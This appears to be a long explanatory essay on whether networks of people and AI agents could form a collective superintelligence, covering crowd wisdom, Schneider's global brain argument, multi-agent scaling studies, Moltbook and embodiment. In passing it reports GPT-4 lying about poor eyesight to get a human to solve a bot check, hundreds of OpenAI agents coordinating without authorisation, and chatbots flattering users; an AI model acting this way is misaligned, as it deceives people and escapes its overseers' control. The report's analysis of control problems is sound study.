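Rosenberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that groups of about 35 people scored at the 97th percentile on an intelligence test they took together, while people who took it alone scored near the average. The best of 35 randomly chosen people should also score at about the 97th percentile (35 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.97), so the groups did about as well as their best member probably would have alone. To support Rosenberg's claim, a group would have to clearly outscore its best member on more than one kind of test.

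### How fast a planetary mind could think

Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away, so a signal needs at least 100 milliseconds to get there. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long. Many of the fibres between its distant regions carry signals at around 10 metres a second, so a signal can cross it in about 15 milliseconds. If travel time were the only source of delay, a brain the size of the Earth would be about seven times slower than a human one.

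In a network of people, however, reading and writing take up most of the time. Suppose someone reads 240 words a minute and types 50. Reading a 200-word message takes 50 seconds and typing a 100-word reply takes two minutes, for a total of 170 seconds, even if the person answers at once and never pauses to think.

| Step | Time | Steps in a row per day |
|---|---|---|
| A signal crosses a brain | 15 milliseconds | 5.8 million |
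| A signal crosses the Earth | 100 milliseconds | 860,000 |
| A person reads a message and replies | 170 seconds | about 500 |

A faster internet would hardly change the bottom row, because the signal takes up less than a thousandth of the time. Organisations add their own delays. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retailer Target, where an employee can react to a shoplifter immediately but the company may take months to work out its procedures for dealing with theft.

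Eight billion people can make up for some of this by working at the same time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out the limits of this approach in 1967. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest equally, they finish this many times faster than one worker:

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

When a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, ten people finish it 5.3 times faster than one person, and eight billion finish it only ten times faster. These figures leave out the time people would need to divide up the work and combine the results. A planetary network can therefore search millions of documents quickly but has much less of an advantage when each idea depends on the one before.

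A mind made only of machines would not have to wait for people to type, but signal delays would still give it a reason not to spread around the globe. Bostrom calculates that any two points in a brain can exchange signals within 10 milliseconds only if the brain is smaller than 0.11 cubic metres. With optical fibre, the same limit allows a machine about 1,000 kilometres across. Bostrom expects very fast minds that need to talk often to move into the same building. Such a mind could still use the internet to gather information and exert influence worldwide, but the parts of its thinking that depend on frequent communication would probably happen in one place.

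### When connection makes groups less intelligent

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the enthusiasm for online crowds in his 2006 essay *Digital Maoism*. He thought that people had begun to treat collectives such as Wikipedia as wiser than any individual author, and that this rewarded bland writing and let everyone avoid responsibility. He still thought crowds could be useful, and that they worked best when someone outside the crowd set the question, a simple result could show whether the answer was good, and individuals controlled the quality of the information. These conditions hold when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, but not when it decides what society should value. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that its editors did not believe in a wise collective and that its articles came from individuals who argued with one another.

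In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border, and let each student answer five times. Only some students saw other people's guesses between attempts. These students' guesses moved closer together and they became more confident, but their average guess did not become significantly more accurate.

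The mathematics of averaging explains how this can happen. For any set of guesses, the squared error of the average guess equals the mean of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the guesses, a measure of their spread. Suppose three people guess that a river is 60, 80 and 130 kilometres long, when its true length is 100. Their average is 90, and the formula gives 967 − 867 = 100, which is 10 squared. They then see one another's guesses and change them to 84, 88 and 98. The average is still 90, and the formula gives 135 − 35 = 100. Each person is now closer to the truth, but the group's average is no more accurate. The guesses also no longer span the true length, and anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust the group more than before.

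Social influence does not always have this effect. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested it again in 2017 with 1,360 people in online networks. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average guess improved, because people further from the truth tended to change their answers more. When one person was connected to everybody else, the group moved toward that person's opinion, whether or not it was right. Social media is closer to the second arrangement, because a few accounts have millions of followers.

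Joseph Bak-Coleman and 16 colleagues made the broadest version of the objection in *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021). Flocks of birds and shoals of fish coordinate well because natural selection has, over a very long time, shaped how their members respond to one another. Social media connected billions of people within about two decades, and companies designed its algorithms mostly to keep people's attention. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues therefore see no reason to expect good collective decisions to emerge on their own. They propose treating the study of collective behavior as a "crisis discipline", like conservation biology, in which researchers must give advice before they fully understand the system.

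The objection doesn't show that large networks are bound to be foolish. Feng Shi and colleagues found in 2019 that Wikipedia articles tended to be better when their editors were a politically polarised mix than when they were all moderates or all on one side. The polarised editors argued more, but the site's rules required them to back up their claims and gave them a reason to agree on a shared text. Most social media platforms have no similar requirement.

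Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. He imagines an organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, yet neglects a danger that destroys it. It would still count as a collective superintelligence if its abilities were great enough. So by his definition, a network could be superintelligent and still make the mistakes that Lanier and Bak-Coleman fear.

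## Whether networks of AI agents change the case

AI agents are programs built on an AI model that use tools and pursue a task over many steps. A network of them avoids the delays that reading and typing impose on a network of people. An agent can read a long document in seconds, and a company can start thousands of agents in an afternoon. Several researchers now expect general intelligence, or something beyond it, to come from a network of agents.

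### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider has made the most detailed philosophical case of this kind. Her Global Brain Argument, which she presented in lectures in Lisbon in June 2024, has four premises:

1. AI gets smarter until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
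3. People become nodes in that system by connecting to it.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

It follows that connected people become part of a global brain. She uses "hyperintelligent" for both superintelligences and what she calls savant systems, which handle many kinds of subject matter and far exceed people at some tasks but have serious deficits at others. She counts today's chatbots as savant systems because they can write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts and flatter their users.

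Her working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that meets five conditions:

- It is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts adapt to one another and to their surroundings without complete central control, as in an economy.
- It draws on a significant amount of the internet's content.
- It has many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention, prediction and memory.
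- It includes nodes such as data centres, sensors and human users.
- It either pursues goals of its own or is under an organisation's control.

Unlike Heylighen's global brain, this is an artificial system that people join, and there could be several.

A node is anything that sends information into the system or computes something for it. A camera that films a beach only sends information, so Schneider calls it a u-node. A person with a phone is a d-node, because information also comes back and affects what the person does next. Brain implants would tighten this feedback loop, but she thinks they may never spread beyond medical use, and her argument does not depend on them.

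Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it. An autonomous one sets goals and acts on them without continuous human oversight. She warns that a leashed-in system could become autonomous over time, even under an authoritarian government determined to keep control of it. She uses "agency" to mean only this capacity for independent action. It need not involve beliefs or desires, so her standard for agency is lower than List and Pettit's. She does not claim that a global brain would have feelings, consciousness or self-awareness.

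### How well the premises hold up

Hyperintelligent AI already exists by Schneider's definition, which includes savant systems. This is a much weaker claim than saying that superintelligence exists. A program that writes a paper in seconds but invents half its references would meet the definition, and connecting to it would not make anyone part of a superintelligence.

Schneider's claim that people become nodes is also easy to accept. When someone lingers over a video, the app shows them more like it, and what they see influences what they look for next. She adds that social media companies select emotional material because it keeps people watching, and she worries that chatbots will do the same with much more knowledge of each user.

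It is harder to show that a global brain exists. Schneider's main candidate is Google's parent company, Alphabet. She says that Google handles about 92 per cent of search engine activity, and that its mail, maps and documents share data and AI models. These services are also hard to avoid, since someone whose office uses Google Docs has to use it too. Alphabet's services arguably meet all five of her conditions already, because control by an organisation is enough to meet the last one.

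Yet Schneider herself is unsure whether a global brain exists, partly because of secrecy. Governments may run "shadow megasystems" that combine public services with their own sensors and computers, and outsiders can't tell how capable or integrated these are. In January 2025 she forecast only that the premise would be true within five to ten years if it was not true already. But because a global brain might always be hidden, nobody could rule one out, even in 2035 or later. To make the forecast testable, she would need a measure of integration and a threshold. She mentions integrated information theory as a possible source of a measure but does not apply it.

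The conclusion depends on the premise that connected people become *part* of the global brain. Two-way feedback does not normally make one thing part of another. A cat and its owner train each other for years without either becoming part of the other. Schneider can reply that a node is by definition a component of the system. The conclusion then follows, but it means little more than that people exchange data with a very large AI system.

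She accepts part of this point when she discusses the extended mind. This is the idea, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that a notebook or device can literally be part of someone's mind. She doubts that using a laptop is enough, but thinks a well-integrated brain implant could be. So her argument could succeed even if nobody scrolling through a phone shares in the global brain's thinking.

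### Systems that arise between companies

Schneider's most useful contribution may be what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. A company can test its own chatbot and change it if it behaves badly, as Microsoft did in 2023 after its Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. But agents from different companies also affect one another, and no company or government has authority over all of them together.

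A case from 2011 shows how this can happen with very simple programs. Two booksellers on Amazon offered the same textbook about flies. One seller's program regularly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one. Since 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27, the price rose by about 27 per cent with each round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

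Neither owner could have found a fault by testing their own program alone, which is the point of Schneider's warning. She also suggests that AI services might combine into "ultra-intelligent" systems, but the booksellers' example doesn't support that, because their two fairly sensible rules combined into a very stupid one.

Schneider's evidence is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to use objects against the opposing team without being told to. Those agents began with no skills and trained against one another for tens of millions of games. Commercial agents that meet online have mostly finished their training beforehand, so the game shows what agents can learn from long competition but not how already trained agents will act together.

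She also raises the network identification problem. One app may serve several AI networks that each use its data differently, so even experts may not be able to say where one network ends and the next begins. This makes the systems harder to control, but it also makes her thesis harder to defend, because it is difficult to show that a system has goals that differ from those of its parts if nobody can draw a boundary around it.

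### General intelligence assembled from many agents

Schneider's argument starts from a system that is already hyperintelligent, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind suggest that no such system is necessary. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it.

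They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. The group can produce an analysis that none of the four could produce alone. The example has dated quickly, because a single agent with a search engine and the ability to run code can now do all these jobs.

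Their argument from cost depends less on what one agent can do. The largest models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will prefer cheap specialists and use other programs to send each task to the right one. This is plausible, but it depends on what coordination costs. Suppose a large model writes a report for $10 and a team of specialists does it for $4, but someone spends an extra $3 worth of time setting up the team and checking its work. The team's total is $7, which saves $3. If AI then becomes ten times cheaper, the large model costs $1 and the team $0.40, but the person's time still costs $3. The team's total is now $3.40, more than three times the cost of the large model.

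Tomašev and colleagues expect these costs to fall too. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent already let agents connect to tools and to one another. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people, and one coordinator can communicate directly with every agent in a group, so a large group may not need layers of management. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the researchers think a patchwork AGI could arrive suddenly, perhaps when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

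They also propose that a network would count as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across enough areas to qualify as general. Monitors could also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The task criterion is more testable than Schneider's definition because it compares the network with its members, though somebody would have to measure what each agent can do by itself.

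People may also belong to the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including them could make the hypothesis trivial, since people can already do everything that people do. They therefore count a mixed group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, only if the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs. Schneider cites an early example from a test of GPT-4, in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, though researchers carried out some of the steps for it. A patchwork in which agents set the objectives would reverse Heylighen's picture, in which people supply the goals and the network serves them.

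Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, place more weight on people. They expect AGI to come from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model can, and they ask how people can govern such networks and live in them. They write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" (quoted in Neely's *Agent networks*, 2026), because it is a temporary combination of models, memories and tools. In their view, the network's intelligence lies mainly in the rules, procedures and precedents that coordinate its members, so a person, a program or a team could fill the same role, much as a court keeps working when its judges retire. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, agrees as far as the quality of the work is concerned but argues that a named person must still be accountable for the whole system.

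Bratton and Agüera y Arcas went further in an earlier article with the sociologist James Evans, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which describes a "society of thought" that debates inside every reasoning model. But if one model is already a society, then a single model that reached AGI would also confirm the forecast that AGI will come from a society, so the forecast cannot fail. It is informative only if "society" means several agents that could also work separately.

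The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed an older theory with a similar name in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He held that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think. *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) quotes his reason, that any other explanation of the mind would go "around in a circle". The members of an AI society, by contrast, are language models that can already write code and pass exams. If such a society performs well, much of the intelligence may already have been in its members.

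### When extra agents help

The best evidence on how working in a team affects AI agents' performance comes from experiments that give the same task to one agent and to a team. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and planning what to build in a game based on *Minecraft*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more of either.

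On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. In the game, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. The difference makes sense, because several agents can study different parts of a company's accounts at once, while each step in a building plan depends on the previous ones. Kim and colleagues also describe a "coordination tax", which arises because team members have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it, while a single agent keeps everything in one place.

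They also found that success on short, self-contained tests can be misleading. On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, scores rose steadily as teams grew, reaching 89 per cent with five agents. Scores did not rise in the same way on tasks that required agents to keep acting in an environment and responding to the results, because errors spread from one agent to the next.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance tends to rise and then fall as more agents join. On abstract algebra and formal logic, it fell from the start. The accuracy of Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.1-70B fell by 27.45 per cent when the number of agents rose from one to eight. The amount of text the agents processed grew roughly with the square of their number. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, two agents need two readings per round and eight need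 56. Newer models might cope better with long and contradictory discussions, but they would still have to process all of that text.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the newcomers have to talk to everyone else. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reviews several studies in which the benefit of extra AI agents levelled off or adding more made results worse. These studies used far fewer agents than a planetary network would have, but they give no reason to expect intelligence to keep growing with the number of agents.

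### Whether a group carries information that no member has

A team can outperform its members just by dividing up the work. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for a more specific sign that a group is more than a collection of individuals. He calls it synergy, meaning information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a bell rings if the coins match. Seeing only one coin doesn't help you predict whether the bell will ring, but you can be certain once you see both.

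In Riedl's experiment, agents played a guessing game that psychologists had used with human groups. Each agent named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents do badly in this game if they all behave alike. Suppose ten agents each start with a guess of 30, for a total of 300, and the target is 323. If they all change their guesses by the same amount each time, the total will always be a multiple of ten and they will never reach 323. They need different roles, such as one agent making small adjustments while the others keep their guesses unchanged.

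To measure synergy, Riedl asked how well the state of the game in one round predicted the group's error in the next. Let V be the group's error, X₁ to Xₙ the guesses of its n agents, and I the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. One of his measures is:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

Suppose the group's current error gives 0.6 bits of information about its next error, and each of ten agents' guesses gives 0.02 bits. Then S = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the whole has predictive information that the individual guesses do not. If each guess gives 0.08 bits instead, S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. S can be negative even when there is synergy, because it counts information the agents share many times. Riedl therefore also used other measures, and compared the real games with versions in which he shuffled the agents' identities or shifted their timing.

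He began with 7,150 games played by groups of 3 to 15 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent, so the odds for a group of 15 were little more than a third of those for a group of three. For the main experiment he used groups of ten and three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | What the group did |
|---|---|
| Rules of the game only | Showed synergy over time, but the agents hardly coordinated |
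| Rules and a personality for each agent | Developed stable differences between agents |
| Rules, personalities and advice to think about what the others might do | Developed differences that also complemented one another and served the goal |

The experiment shows that wording alone can turn a set of identical models into something more like a team, even when they can't talk to each other. Riedl does not claim that the team beats a single agent, and it almost certainly wouldn't at this game. An agent that controlled the whole total could find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the remaining range each time.

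*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes, as a general standard, that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This would rule out many loose claims, but even two coins and a bell meet the standard, so meeting it would be weak evidence for a global brain.

Some collectives do behave like one learner in a stricter sense. Ananthaswamy describes a 2025 result by researchers in Canada and Germany, who showed that simple agents such as bees, when following certain simple rules, are mathematically equivalent to a single larger agent that tries out many environments in parallel. A swarm choosing a nest site can therefore learn as a unit even though no bee compares all the sites. But the bees share a problem and a rule for solving it, while agents with competing owners usually do not.

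### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, an open network of AI agents, went online in January 2026. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for agents, which post through a programming interface while people watch. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness or preaching a religion called Crustafarianism had spread around the world, and some observers spoke of a "liftoff" for AI.

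The site soon had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), but far fewer took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

People were responsible for much of what made the site famous. Anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name, and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to estimate what share of them involved people. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has intervened.

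Li used the regularity of an agent's posts to judge whether a human was influencing it. He divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, only about 15 per cent of active agents were clearly autonomous and about 55 per cent showed human influence, with the rest in between. None of the six viral episodes he examined began with a clearly autonomous agent.

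Timing is indirect evidence of human involvement, since a technical fault can also make an agent's activity irregular. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public records alone cannot settle how much people contributed. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* overstates the agents' independence by describing the site as having no human users in the loop. *Autoreflection* (2026) criticises sceptics for ignoring another of Li's findings, that tens of thousands of agents really were active behind the spectacle.

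Those agents' interactions were not very social. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts linked the agents, as in human networks, but more than 90% of comments in its data from the first few days received no reply. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more group behavior. Agents responded strongly to upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others, but they showed little emotional reciprocity and seldom held real conversations.

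*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that when the agents' standing instructions changed, the amount of posting and spam changed almost overnight. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests that these came from the underlying models. Much of what looked like a society's behaviour therefore came from instructions people had written and from training before the agents met.

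Moltbook counts against the idea that connecting enough parts is enough to produce a mind. Its very many agents were well connected, and each was far more capable than a neuron. It is a weaker test of networks whose agents work on a shared task, because most of Moltbook's agents had no common task and little lasting memory.

In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents coordinated with one another without authorisation, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in ways nobody intended, which supports Schneider's concern about control. Ananthaswamy asks whether the group could do something that its members probably could not have done alone. This can't be judged from the number of agents, because each one ran on an advanced model. To show that the group had a new ability, researchers would have to compare it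 with one agent given the same total computing time, and with the same number of agents working separately. The agents also all belonged to one company, so the incident was not an example of a system forming between companies.

### Whether strong single models replace the network

As single models improve, they take over tasks that used to need a team. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents helped little or did harm once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a set of problems. The patchwork hypothesis depends on every agent having gaps that others can fill, so the opportunity for a patchwork to form may end if one model fills most of those gaps first.

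But people will also give better models harder tasks, some of which will again be too large for one agent. Strong models would then be parts of a larger system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, defines artificial superintelligence as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in almost every field. According to the summary in *After AGI*, either one system or a collective could meet this definition. The same summary lists how digital minds differ from human experts: their owners can copy them, speed them up, pause them and let them share what they have learned. A company with one model as good as a leading engineer could run ten thousand copies of it the same day.

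Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, a weakness that Tomašev and colleagues underrate when they list a shared base model among the advantages of AI groups. Suppose three agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 of the time, or about 90 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, no better than one agent. Copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They can still save time by dividing a job, but they are less useful for catching one another's errors.

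The owner would probably keep such a collective in one data centre, as Bostrom expected of very fast minds. The collective might well become superintelligent, but it would be one company's system with an internet connection, very different from a mind made up of everyone and everything online.

The internet would matter more where agents with different owners meet, for example to buy and sell. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI in this form as a "state of affairs" in an economy rather than an entity. That seems right, since a buyer's agent bargains for a low price and a seller's agent for a high one, however intelligent both are.

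## Whether intelligence can do without a body

If a buyer's agent pays too much, the buyer goes short and the agent loses nothing. Some philosophers and biologists think that a thing with nothing to lose cannot be intelligent in the way that people and animals are. Their view belongs to the embodiment thesis, which holds that intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts in the world and has needs of its own. As an objection to the global brain, it runs as follows:

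1. Brains evolved to control bodies, and thinking still depends on the ability to sense and act.
2. Things have meaning and value only for a being that acts among them and has something at stake.
3. The network has no body and nothing at stake.
4. So the network lacks the kind of intelligence that people and animals have.

### Why thinking might need a body

A young sea squirt swims with the help of a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock for life and breaks down most of the nervous system it used to swim. The biologist Johannes Jaeger defends the embodiment thesis in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023). He quotes the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's view that nervous systems evolved by extending an animal's control further into the world. But what a trait evolved to do doesn't limit what it can do now. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before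 any dinosaur used them to fly.

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) that thinking depends on acting. They drew on an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in pairs. One kitten walked around in a harness that pulled a small carriage, and the other rode in it. Both saw much the same things, but only the walker controlled what it saw. The walkers later got around normally, while the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges as if they were blind. The passengers had bodies too, so they had lacked only control. This is good evidence about learning to move by sight, but it doesn't show that doing mathematics requires a body.

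The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied the objection to the network itself in *On the Internet* (2001). He argued that people can usually tell what is relevant without working it out, because they have similar bodies and needs. Someone looking for a restaurant tonight, for instance, doesn't need to be told that it should be close enough to get to. Computers lack this sense, so Dreyfus doubted that search engines could find the useful pages on a growing web. He also thought that online students could become competent but not expert, because experts learn by taking risks and caring when they fail.

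Search engines turned out much better than Dreyfus feared, but his premise that judging relevance requires a body may still be true. PageRank uses links made by people, who have bodies, and so relies on their judgement of what is relevant.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles objects to the way engineers think about information. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) describes "how information lost its body", meaning how people came to regard it as separate from the material forms that carry it. According to the National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity*, she points out that digital computing still sits between analogue inputs and outputs for human interpreters. Her criticism applies to anyone who speaks of a mind in the network as independent of any material form. A message always needs a carrier, such as paper, a cable or a screen, but this doesn't show that the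 carrier has to be alive.

### Why Heylighen rejects a superintelligence in a box

Heylighen accepts much of the embodiment thesis. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he used it against Chalmers, who had argued that AI of human level would design better AI, which would design better AI still, until the result surpassed people as far as people surpass mice. Heylighen's case against this has four main steps:

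1. Intelligence develops through a rich exchange with the world, in which a creature acts, perceives the results and corrects itself.
2. An AI shut up in a computer has no such exchange, so it resembles the philosophers' imaginary brain that is kept alive in a vat.
3. It also lacks the values that a rich environment gives a living creature, so its attempts to improve itself bring smaller and smaller gains.
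4. People connected by computers already have billions of bodies that sense and act, so superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network that includes them.

He illustrates the shrinking gains by repeatedly taking the square root of a number. Starting from 100, the results are 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and they approach 1 without passing it. A closed system that keeps feeding its output back into itself would level off in the same way.

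The example shows that such a process can settle down, but not that it must. If you start at 1.1 and keep squaring, you get 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.59, and the numbers grow without limit. Taking the square root and squaring both leave 1 unchanged, but the two functions have different slopes at that point, and the slope is roughly the factor by which each step multiplies a small distance from 1. The slope is ½ for the square root, so the distance roughly halves each time, and 2 for the square, so it roughly doubles. To show that self-improving AI converges, Heylighen would need evidence that it resembles the square root more than the square.

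The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a similar objection, that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity*, his response to 26 commentaries, that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each improvement, so the improvements cannot shrink towards nothing. He acknowledges that critics can still deny that improvements of that size will continue, but they then need a reason based on AI and not just on arithmetic.

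A limit might also lie far above human ability. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. After about four hours it was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its progress later levelled off, so this closed system did converge, but at a superhuman level. Heylighen's argument about values is stronger, because AlphaZero's designers had specified what counted as winning. Outside games, people often disagree about what counts as an improvement.

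### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replies that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in." Engineers could give an AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain and its physical and cultural surroundings. He thinks this also answers Heylighen's worry about values, since Heylighen's only reason for thinking an AI would lack them is that it would lack a rich environment.

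A robot body has an advantage over a simulated one, because a simulation contains only what its designers knew and what follows from that. An AI could learn to walk in a simulation, but it could not find out whether a new drug is safe unless someone had got the relevant chemistry right. A robot in a laboratory could run the experiment. Chalmers grants that simulating an environment may take more resources than simulating a brain alone, and he allows another century for that work.

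Chalmers's reply succeeds against Heylighen's claim that *only* a network with people in it could become superintelligent. If bodies matter because they sense and act, machines can have them too. But if they matter because living things can be hurt or die, adding a robot arm makes no obvious difference, and he would need a further argument.

### What language models learn without senses

Heylighen's argument suggests that an AI without senses should do well only at narrow, formal problems. Language models are the closest available test of this. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Mathematics is a formal subject, but models of the same general kind also write computer programs, draft contracts and advise people on their marriages. Their range is much wider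 than a strict version of the embodiment thesis would predict.

But these models learned from people. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text that trained GPT-3. People with bodies wrote nearly all of it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model "exploits this grounding without possessing it", because the text already records what people learned by seeing, touching and living together. PageRank similarly relied on people's judgement. Heylighen seems to have been wrong that general ability requires direct contact with the world, but nobody has yet achieved such ability in a system cut off from people who have that contact.

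Xu and colleagues tested which parts of human concepts a model can recover from text. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 features and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. For each feature, they checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings match each other.

| Type of feature | Example | Comparisons | No shortfall found |
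|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | How exciting is "flower"? | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience "flower" by smelling? | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | How much do you experience "flower" through actions of the torso? | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the lower two rows. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, came closer to people on features related to vision than the two models trained on text alone. The results fit the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving.

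The models in that experiment are now old. In 2026 Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract words, such as "justice". People often mentioned feelings and other inner states, while the models relied more on related words. The researchers sorted the answers into categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The researchers estimated that the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97.

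The gap was much smaller when they asked the models directly how strongly a word relates to, for example, emotion or touch. On these questions the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when answering freely. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which extra training on some of the human ratings improved models' scores on sensory and motor features, which also suggests that part of the shortfall comes from how models use their knowledge.

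Qiu (2025) reports that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone and even match patterns of brain activity, which appears to conflict with the findings above. The results may be compatible, since a model could learn which concepts resemble one another without learning how much of the resemblance depends on smell or movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise a difficulty for all such studies. Nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains, so a model trained on text is not a clean example of a mind without senses.

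None of these experiments measured how well the models solve problems. A program that associates "justice" with "law" and "court" more than with anger may still reason well about a contract. The evidence supports the claim that bodies shape human concepts, but not that a system without a body must be less capable.

### A thinker with no senses at all

Philosophers have asked whether thought without senses is possible even in principle. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in empty space, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, goes further and imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or mental images. He begins with arithmetic. Such a being could judge that one plus one is two, then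 prove that there are infinitely many primes.

Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of a pure thinker, we should accept that one is possible unless someone finds a reason against it. He looks for such a reason in several theories of the mind and finds that each has a weak and a strong form, and that only the strong form would rule out a pure thinker. For example, the body plausibly helps to constitute some thinking, but it is much less plausible that it helps to constitute all thinking, including arithmetic.

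He also says that a pure thinker could not fully understand "red" or "painful" and would not know how to ride a bicycle. Without any connection to the world, it arguably could not think about a particular person such as Barack Obama. Being able to read and write would help, because Obama is part of the cause of what people write about him. A being that picked up his name from their sentences could refer to him, as people refer to historical figures they have never met.

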